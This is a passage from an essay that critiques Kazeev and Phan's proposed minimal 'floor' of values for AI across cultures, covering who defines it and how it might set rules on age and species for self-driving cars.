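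The obvious objection is that the floor is a product of one culture, and Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence of it comes from within a tradition. They reply that its requirements differ in kind from the values they exclude, since accuracy depends on the facts, competence on outcomes and honesty on what the speaker believes, whatever the population prefers. This is convincing for accuracy, because a vote can't change whether a treatment works. It is less convincing for competence, because somebody has to choose which outcome counts, and Kazeev and Phan accept that this choice can itself be a dispute about values.

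The floor also seems too low to support some of Kazeev and Phan's conclusions. They want it to stop AI from endorsing practices such as caste segregation and domestic violence. Yet they report that parents may lawfully hit their children at home in more than 130 jurisdictions. Accuracy would require a chatbot to mention the developmental harm, but a parent who accepts the facts and still values obedience more has broken none of the four requirements. Kazeev and Phan use "lawfulness" to mean predictable and impartial rules, not obedience to every statute. That protects users from unjust laws but doesn't protect the child from being hit. The floor would need a moral principle to do that, such as a ban on cruelty, and people would disagree about its limits.

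Somebody has to decide what the floor contains. Kazeev and Phan think this requires no new institution, because public benchmarks, audits and safety institutes already do much of what one would do. They want developers to publish each version of the floor with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. They are wary of having all stakeholders negotiate the floor, since people who hold values below it might vote those values in. But nobody can exclude such people without first knowing where the floor is. Gârbacea would rely on open deliberation and a right to contest the result, as legal systems do, and accepts that disagreement about values will continue.

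This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. A pooled standard has to answer every question, while a floor requires agreement on only a few prohibitions, and cultures agree more about those. Nearly every group in the accident studies preferred saving humans over animals, and every society in the study of intentions excused self-defence. It would be better to base a floor on what each group, including the people most exposed to harm, refuses to accept than on average ratings.

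For the cars, such a floor might require them to spare humans before animals and never to consider race or social status. It would leave the question of age open. The regulator couldn't settle that question by appealing to the law, because it is deciding what the law should be. Each country could instead set its own rule on age. Germany's ethics commission rejected distinctions by age, but another country could allow them, and a car could change its rule at the border as drivers already do with speed limits. People who disagree with their country's rule would still have to live with it, but they would know what it was and could campaign to change it.
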